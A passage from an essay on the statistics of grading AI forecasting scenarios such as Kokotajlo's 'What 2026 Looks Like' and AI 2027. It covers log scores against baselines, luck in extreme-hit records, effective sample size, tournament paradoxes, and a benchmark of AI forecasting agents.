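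This sensitivity can also cause trouble, because nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event had a 1% or a 0.1% chance, yet the difference is worth 2.3 points. If the baseline gives an event 0% and it happens, the credit is infinite, and so is the penalty for a writer who gives 100% to a claim that fails. The grader should therefore keep all probabilities within a range fixed beforehand, such as 2% to 98%. This matters most for the no-change forecast, which gives 0% to every dramatic event.

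The wording of a claim can affect the score just as much. On the looser reading of Kokotajlo's prediction about chip exports, the base rate is about 95%, so a correct forecast of 80% loses 0.17. On the stricter reading, if the baseline gives it 10%, a correct forecast of 80% earns 2.08.

### When the writer gave no probabilities

Scenarios rarely contain probabilities, so the grader usually has no p to put into the formula. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* quotes one claim from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario that does come with a baseline. Kokotajlo cited an article's figures for the world chatbot market, about $2 billion a year with projected growth of around 30% a year, and predicted faster growth. If 30% was the article's middle estimate, the baseline probability for his claim is 50%, but he didn't say how sure he was.

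The best approach is to ask scenario writers to give a probability for each claim when they publish. Readers can then also tell which claims are forecasts and which are illustrations. This doesn't help with existing scenarios, because their writers now know much of what happened.

For an older scenario, the grader can assign one common confidence, such as 80%, to every claim. This is quick, but it gives a passing detail the same confidence as the main plot. It also penalises writers for including background that everyone expected, which they would probably have put at 90% or more. The grader can avoid that penalty by scoring a claim as 0 whenever the baseline's probability is above the common confidence.

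Another option needs no probabilities from the writer at all. The grader ranks the claims by the baseline's probability, groups similar ones, and compares the number that came true in each group with the number the baseline implied. In this invented scenario of 40 claims, the last column gives the relative log score at a common confidence of 80%:

| Baseline's probability | Claims | Hits the baseline implied | Actual hits | Score at 80% |
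|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 4 | −0.71 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 | −0.85 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 18 | −0.73 |

In every group, the writer matched or beat the baseline's count but had a negative score. Judging by the counts, the writer picked bold claims well, since four of the ten came true when the baseline implied one. The scores are negative because being 80% sure of all those claims would have been badly overconfident.

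The grader made up the 80%, so the score shouldn't decide the verdict. With the last group set to 0, the writer's total is −1.56 at a common confidence of 80% but 2.50 at 60%. For an old scenario, it seems better to report the counts as the main result and give the log score at several confidence levels. The counts don't reward wild guessing either, because a writer who adds 20 claims, each with a baseline probability of 10%, needs two more hits to keep up with the baseline.

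### Why detail makes a story less likely but more informative

Adding a detail to a story can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. But it can also make each part more informative, because a specific claim leaves more room to disagree with the baseline. A correct prediction can earn at most ln(1 ÷ b) on the relative log score, where b is the probability the baseline gave it. If the baseline gives a 90% chance that the United States restricts chip exports to China this decade, a writer who predicts this can earn at most 0.11. If it gives a 5% chance that the restrictions come in the autumn of 2022, a correct prediction of that date can earn up to 3.0.

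Suppose a story has five details. If the earlier ones have happened, each detail has a 50% chance in the writer's forecast and a 20% chance in the baseline. The whole story then has a probability of 3.1% in the writer's forecast and 0.03% in the baseline. Both probabilities are low, but the writer's is about 98 times as high.

A story scored as a single claim will probably fail and lose the writer only 0.03 points, so the grader learns almost nothing from the result. The grader can instead score the details one at a time, adding 0.92 points for each hit and subtracting 0.47 for each miss. A story whose first three details are right and whose fourth is wrong then still earns 2.28 points, and the grader can leave the fifth ungraded because it depended on the fourth.

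Specific details improve a writer's score only if the writer knows something about them. Someone who picks the month of an export ban at random and claims to be 80% sure will usually score badly. This is a good reason to score AI 2027's dates and company valuations separately from its plot, and to ask its authors which details they would have bet on.

### Forecasters who called extreme outcomes

Readers tend to remember a forecaster's most startling hits. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) asked whether such hits identify good forecasters, meaning those accurate on average over a wide range of forecasts. They built a formal model of forecasting, ran two laboratory experiments, and studied economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's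 *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

Denrell and Fang defined an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They counted how often each economist had made a similarly extreme forecast when such an outcome occurred. Economists who did this more often tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of about 0.53. In the *Harvard Business Review* interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) described the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six in all. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%.

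Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited his prediction to a visit to a Californian clothing maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider everything they know seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single piece of evidence predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one occurs.

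In an invented example, two forecasters predict a quantity that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Both see the same signal, which is the true value plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster allows for the noise and predicts half the signal, while the reckless one predicts all of it.

| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of forecasting more than 1.5 when the outcome is 2 | 16% | 69% |
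| Average squared error over all outcomes | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two forecasters had the same information. The reckless one is about four times as likely to call the extreme outcome but has twice the average squared error.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster made the best possible forecasts, and another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each. Over all the cases, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the best forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16, so the extremist looked better.

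They then tried this on real data, using four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Grading only the most extreme tenth of quarters changed the models' ranking. It also made all four seem better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe. They concluded that the only real remedy is to grade every case. A grader can safely group cases by what someone forecast, as in the table of 40 claims, but not by what happened.

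Selective grading also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check forecasts only after an extreme event, a forecaster can overstate the event's probability without penalty. An AI scenario that ends in catastrophe could benefit in the same way if readers revisited it only after a disaster.

### When this applies to a scenario writer

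Denrell and Fang's finding is a good reason not to trust a writer on the basis of two or three startling hits, especially if the writer made many bold claims and nobody counted the misses. It applies most strongly to events such as thefts and elections, which even well-informed people struggle to predict. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist stopped looking better once the outcomes became predictable enough.

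The survey evidence covers only three years, and part of the correlation is built in because economists who often stray from the average prediction will tend to have both more extreme hits and larger errors. That supports Denrell and Fang's point about counting hits, but it doesn't make a bold hit a bad sign in a fully graded record. The total already includes the misses, so the hit still earns 2.08 on the relative log score.

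A grader can learn something from correct bold predictions by comparing writers who took similar risks. If two forecasters make the same number of bold predictions, the one who knows more will usually get more of them right. Denrell therefore goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all.

A forecast can also look extreme only because the consensus is poor. Someone who in August 2021 had good reasons to forecast a MATH score of 50% for the following June would have looked reckless beside Hypermind's forecasters, but would have been almost exactly right. Conversely, calls that seem bold to the public may be ordinary among specialists, as Kokotajlo says his were. Similarly, Denrell considers Nate Silver, who called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 election, a good forecaster, but says he was only saying more precisely what many others were saying.

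### Testing a forecaster alone or against a rival

Economic theorists have asked whether any test can tell a real expert from a bluffer. In the usual setup, a forecaster announces probabilities as events unfold, and a tester passes or fails the forecaster by comparing those probabilities with the outcomes. The tester doesn't know the true probabilities but wants a test that anyone who knows them will pass. Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that someone who knows nothing can also pass any such test, whatever happens.

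The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature was generating the events could pass by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know this can do about as well by drawing forecasts at random from a suitable distribution.

A much simpler trick works on some tests. A tester might check only that events with a stated probability of 1.8% happen about 1.8% of the time. Anyone who gave that probability for all of Finley's districts and periods would pass without being able to tell a dangerous day from a quiet one. Sandroni's result is stronger, because his forecaster doesn't need to know how common tornadoes are.

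There are ways around the result. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that some tests can catch an ignorant forecaster, but only by using predictions that depend on data not yet available. For example, a tester might ask what the forecaster would expect next year if the chip shortage ended, and if it didn't. A scenario that follows a single path doesn't include such conditional predictions. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing can also work if the tester starts with beliefs about how the world might behave and accepts a small chance of failing a real expert.

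Comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify which one. The tester doesn't need to know anything about those probabilities beforehand or get answers to "what if" questions, and can reach any desired level of reliability within a fixed time.

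The relative log score can serve as a reputation of this kind. The tester starts by trusting the writer and the baseline equally, at odds of 1 to 1. After each claim, the tester multiplies the odds by the writer's probability for what happened, divided by the baseline's. If the writer assigned a claim 80% and the baseline was 10%, a hit raises the odds to 8 to 1. A miss on another claim with the same probabilities then lowers them to about 1.8 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is the writer's total relative log score.

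Long shots don't help a writer who knows no more than the baseline. If the baseline's 10% is correct, the writer's odds rise eightfold one time in ten and fall to about 0.22 times their previous value the other nine times. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22, which is 1. As long as the baseline's probabilities are correct and take account of earlier outcomes, the chance that the writer ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however many wild guesses they make.

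Lerch and colleagues note that comparing two forecasters' total log scores has the same form as a likelihood-ratio test. If one forecaster has the true probabilities, no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to identify that forecaster. This is useful for scenarios because they offer few claims to score.

In AI, though, scenario writers don't know the true probabilities, and a trend line doesn't provide them either, so a writer can beat the baseline and still forecast poorly. The comparison is still worth making, because readers who reject a forecast have to rely on something else. *On comparison of expert* (2017) makes this argument about experts in general, and says that the literature on testing them has almost entirely ignored comparisons.

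*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), one of the few exceptions, checks each forecaster's probabilities separately for each combination of probabilities the others gave. To test a scenario this way, a grader might collect the claims that the writer put at 80% and the baseline at 10%, and count how many came true. If about 80% did, the writer was right to disagree. If about 10% did, the baseline was right, and if about 45% did, neither was.

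## Why a handful of graded scenarios proves little

Even with a fair baseline and a proper score, luck averages out only over many claims. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer marked 19 of 35 claims (54%) fully correct. Even if all his marks are right, 35 claims are a small sample, and the score would have changed noticeably if a few events had gone the other way.

### Thirty-five claims, or about three

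Suppose first that the claims are independent, so that one coming true makes no other more or less likely. The usual measure of luck in a hit rate is then its standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the hit rate and n is the number of claims. For 19 out of 35, the standard error is 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. A writer's true hit rate is the share they would get right on a very long list of similar claims. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For Kokotajlo, that range is roughly 38% to 70%, so his score is about as consistent with getting most such claims wrong as with getting two-thirds of them right.

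But the claims aren't independent. Much of Kokotajlo's story depends on the premise that companies would keep building larger language models and that the models would keep improving. That premise helped his claims about chatbots, revenue and the size of training runs come true together, and many of them would have failed if it had been wrong.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

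effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between pairs of claims, which is 0 if the claims are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Correlation multiplies the variance of the hit rate by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where n is the number of claims. Dividing n by that factor gives the equivalent number of independent claims. Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people from one household.

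With an average correlation of 0.3, the 35 claims are worth 35 ÷ 11.2, or about three:

| Average correlation | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% range for the true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 38% to 70% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 29% to 77% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 24% to 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 15% to 89% |

In an invented example, a story rests on one premise that has an even chance of being true. Each claim in the story has a 77% chance of coming true if the premise is true and a 23% chance if it is false, which makes the correlation between any two claims about 0.3. The writer can expect about 27 hits out of 35 claims if the premise is true and about 8 if it is false, so the score depends mostly on that one premise. Extracting more claims from the story barely helps, because at this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

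Nobody has measured the correlation among Kokotajlo's claims, and we can't estimate it from his scenario alone because we have only one set of outcomes. Either independent or correlated claims could produce 19 hits and 16 misses. A correlation of 0.3 may be too high for his essay, because it covers many topics, and a claim about chip factories has little to do with one about propaganda. For AI 2027, 0.3 could easily be too low, because so much of the plot depends on one idea.

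Comparing the writer with a baseline removes some of this shared luck. If both assume that scaling continues, the assumption helps or hurts both, and the gap between their scores hardly changes. But their disagreements on several questions often have a single cause. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2022, so a writer who expected language models to improve faster could have beaten them on both tests with one correct judgement.

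### How large a lead has to be

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how much luck affects the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores on the same n independent questions. If the root-mean-square difference between their probabilities is d, the standard deviation of the gap is at most d ÷ √n. If one of them knows the true probabilities, that forecaster's expected lead is d².

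Small differences in skill are therefore very hard to detect. When d is 0.1, the expected lead is only 0.01. Over 100 questions with true chances near 50%, the standard deviation is also about 0.01, and the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time. It takes 400 questions to bring that down to about 2%. The same formulas give the number of questions at which the expected lead reaches two standard deviations, which is at most 4 ÷ d²:

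| Typical difference in probabilities | Expected lead of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 44 |

On 35 independent claims, a writer who knew every true probability might not clearly beat a baseline that was typically 30 percentage points off. If the claims are so correlated that they provide only as much information as three independent ones, the test is nearly useless for detecting any realistic amount of skill.

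MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football's World Cup. He won the first one, in 2010, by 0.002 over 64 matches. The runner-up, his head of department, had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a lead of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

### Picking the winner from a crowd

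People usually hear about an old scenario because it seems to have come true, and this makes luck look like skill. Suppose twenty writers each make 35 independent claims, each with a 40% chance of being right. The average writer will get 14 right. The best of the twenty will, on average, get between 19 and 20 right, a little over 55%, which is about what Kokotajlo got. Any particular writer has only a 6% chance of getting 19 or more, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will.

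| Writers, each with a true hit rate of 40% | Expected score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 100 | 61% |

It is unclear which row applies to Kokotajlo, because there is no good count of the AI scenarios people wrote around 2021. He wrote his for a workshop connected with an AI Impacts project that collected "vignettes", short stories about how AI might change the world. Other participants wrote vignettes too. The book *AI 2041*, by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, came out the month after Kokotajlo's essay, but its stories are set too far ahead to grade. His essay seems to be the only scenario from that time that has been graded claim by claim. Spicer graded it more than three years later, and a story that had plainly failed by then would have been much less likely to attract a grader.

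Few people write year-by-year accounts of AI with checkable figures, so the row for five writers may be more realistic than the row for a hundred. The table could also understate the problem, because it treats the claims as independent. In the example with one premise, if ten of the twenty writers had bet on the premise and it held, all ten would score around 77%, and a reader who looked only at those ten would think they were unusually good forecasters.

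Attention also works like a winner-take-all prize. MacKay points out that such a prize gives forecasters who are behind a reason to state bolder probabilities than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

Picking the top scorer is misleading even when some forecasters are better than others. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a typical error of 20 points gave a probability 20 points too high or too low, at random, on each question. In most one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was 5 points smaller had about a three-in-four chance of scoring better. Yet the tournament winner was most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate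 contestants never won.

The most accurate contestants in a forecasting tournament give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate ones do worse on average, but their scores are more spread out, and with so many of them, some will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. Aldous gives the numbers for a simpler tournament in which every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors then always add up to 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random will average 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 300 contestants, the winning total will be around 23, which is better than a perfect forecaster can get.

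The effect was weaker when even the best contestants had errors of at least 5 to 15 points. More accurate contestants were more likely to win, though the winner still often came from outside the handful of best forecasters. AI forecasting is probably more like this case, since nobody in 2021 was close to knowing the true probabilities. Aldous also warns that his model is too simple, because contestants' errors in it are independent, while real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. His result still means that Kokotajlo could have written the most accurate scenario of 2021 without being the best forecaster of AI, and that better forecasters may have written scenarios nobody remembers, but it isn't a reason to think that a writer who did well is probably mediocre.

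### Counting whole scenarios

A grader can avoid estimating the correlation among claims by scoring each scenario as a single win or loss against the baseline. If a writer is no better than the baseline, each scenario has an even chance of winning.

| Scenarios, all of which beat the baseline | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |

Scientists conventionally ask for a result that luck would produce less than one time in 20, which here takes five wins in a row. If each scenario covers five years and none overlap, a writer would need 25 years to get there. If 32 writers with no skill each wrote five scenarios, on average one of them would win all five times.

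This count ignores the size of each win, so it gives too little credit to a writer who beat the baseline by a huge margin. But it also treats the scenarios as independent, and two by the same author may not be. "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027 both predict that language models will keep improving quickly. If their results had a correlation of 0.6, the chance of both winning by luck would rise from 25% to 40%. Kokotajlo's count is zero so far because nobody has scored either scenario against a baseline on the same claims.

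### Where there is enough data

Other kinds of forecasting do produce enough data to separate skill from luck. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the American intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). The organisers then invited the top 2% to work as superforecasters in the next season.

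If the superforecasters had reached the top 2% by luck, their accuracy should have fallen towards the average the following year, and only about 2% of them would have finished in the top 2% again. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running. About 70% kept their status each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which Kokotajlo researched and wrote. Some of this persistence may have come about because the organisers put the superforecasters in elite teams, and working in a team improved accuracy.

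Among forecasters in general, past results predicted later ones less well. Atanasov and Himmelstein give correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in successive seasons. For people who traded in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. AI Impacts cites a correlation of 0.65 from a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, which may be higher because the book measured performance differently or covered a different group. Skill persisted by all of these measures, but even a season of 100 questions left a lot of uncertainty about how someone would do in the next.

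About 21 questions can rank forecasters fairly well, given the right kind of data. When researchers randomly split the questions of each of 515 forecasters from the project into two sets of about that size, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.75. These forecasters stated probabilities, could revise them until the question closed, and got a score for each day relative to others answering the same question. Both sets also came from the same period, so someone who worked hard and revised often had that advantage in both. A scenario writer makes one attempt, usually without probabilities, and no one else answers the same questions.

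Tests of AI forecasters can be much larger than a handful of scenarios. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a FutureSearch benchmark of 1,417 questions that people could have asked in October 2025 and whose answers were known by December. Because the AI systems search a stored copy of the web, researchers can rerun the same test. The questions cover regulation, courts, markets, weather, space launches and other subjects, which keeps the correlations between them low.

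Liptay and colleagues say the benchmark can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. The best of the four AI systems they compared, which used Claude Opus 4.6, led the next best by 0.012, with a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.021. With only 35 questions of the same kind, that range would be more than six times as wide, from about −0.05 to 0.07, which is too wide to tell which system was better.

The benchmark also shows another kind of luck. The researchers ran the Claude system eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 75 of them, its forecast was on the correct side of 50% in some runs but not in others. People are inconsistent too, so a scenario writer who started again a week later might have told a somewhat different story, but graders see only the published version.

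### What a small sample can still show

Kokotajlo's record is weak evidence of skill, but it is still evidence. The wide ranges above include excellent hit rates, so they don't show that he lacks skill. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a small sample should change someone's opinion.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that a writer is skilled, which is odds of 1 to 4. Let a skilled writer get 55% of such claims right and a writer no better than the baseline get 40%. These numbers are invented. Each hit multiplies the odds by 0.55 ÷ 0.40, or 1.375, and each miss multiplies them by 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. After 19 hits and 16 misses:

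1.375¹⁹ × 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 4.3

The odds rise from 1 to 4 to slightly better than even, and the reader's belief in skill rises from 20% to about 52%. Correlation weakens this. A rough correction is to raise the 4.3 to the power of the effective sample size divided by 35:

| Average correlation | Multiplier on the odds | Belief in skill, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 26% |
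| 0.3 | 1.1 | 22% |

With correlated claims, Kokotajlo's record is therefore a reason to take him only a little more seriously than an unknown writer. A reader who had other grounds for trusting him would start and end with more confidence in him. The calculation also assumes that the reader chose the writer before seeing the results. If the reader picked him because he scored best among twenty, the increase should be smaller still, because at least one of twenty writers without skill would score that well 72% of the time.

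A second scenario by the same author avoids that problem if it is published before the outcomes are known, because readers have already singled out the writer and the other nineteen writers no longer matter. If the claims are independent, a writer whose true hit rate is 40% has a 6% chance of getting 19 or more right again, while one whose true rate is 55% has about a 60% chance.

Grading the first scenario again can correct for a careless or biased grader, and the disagreements over Kurzweil show how much that can matter. But it doesn't remove any luck in the results, because the events are the same. If claims within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, finding 35 more claims in the first scenario raises the effective sample size from 3.1 to only 3.2. Adding 35 claims from a second scenario with unrelated premises would raise it from 3.1 to 6.2. If the two scenarios share some premises,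 so that claims in different scenarios have a correlation of 0.1, the total would be about 4.8.

AI 2027 is the obvious second test of Kokotajlo's forecasting. It shares some premises with the 2021 essay, but its central prediction, faster AI research, is new. He wrote it with several other people, so a good result would be evidence about the team more than about him, and a weaker guide to how his next forecast would do without them.
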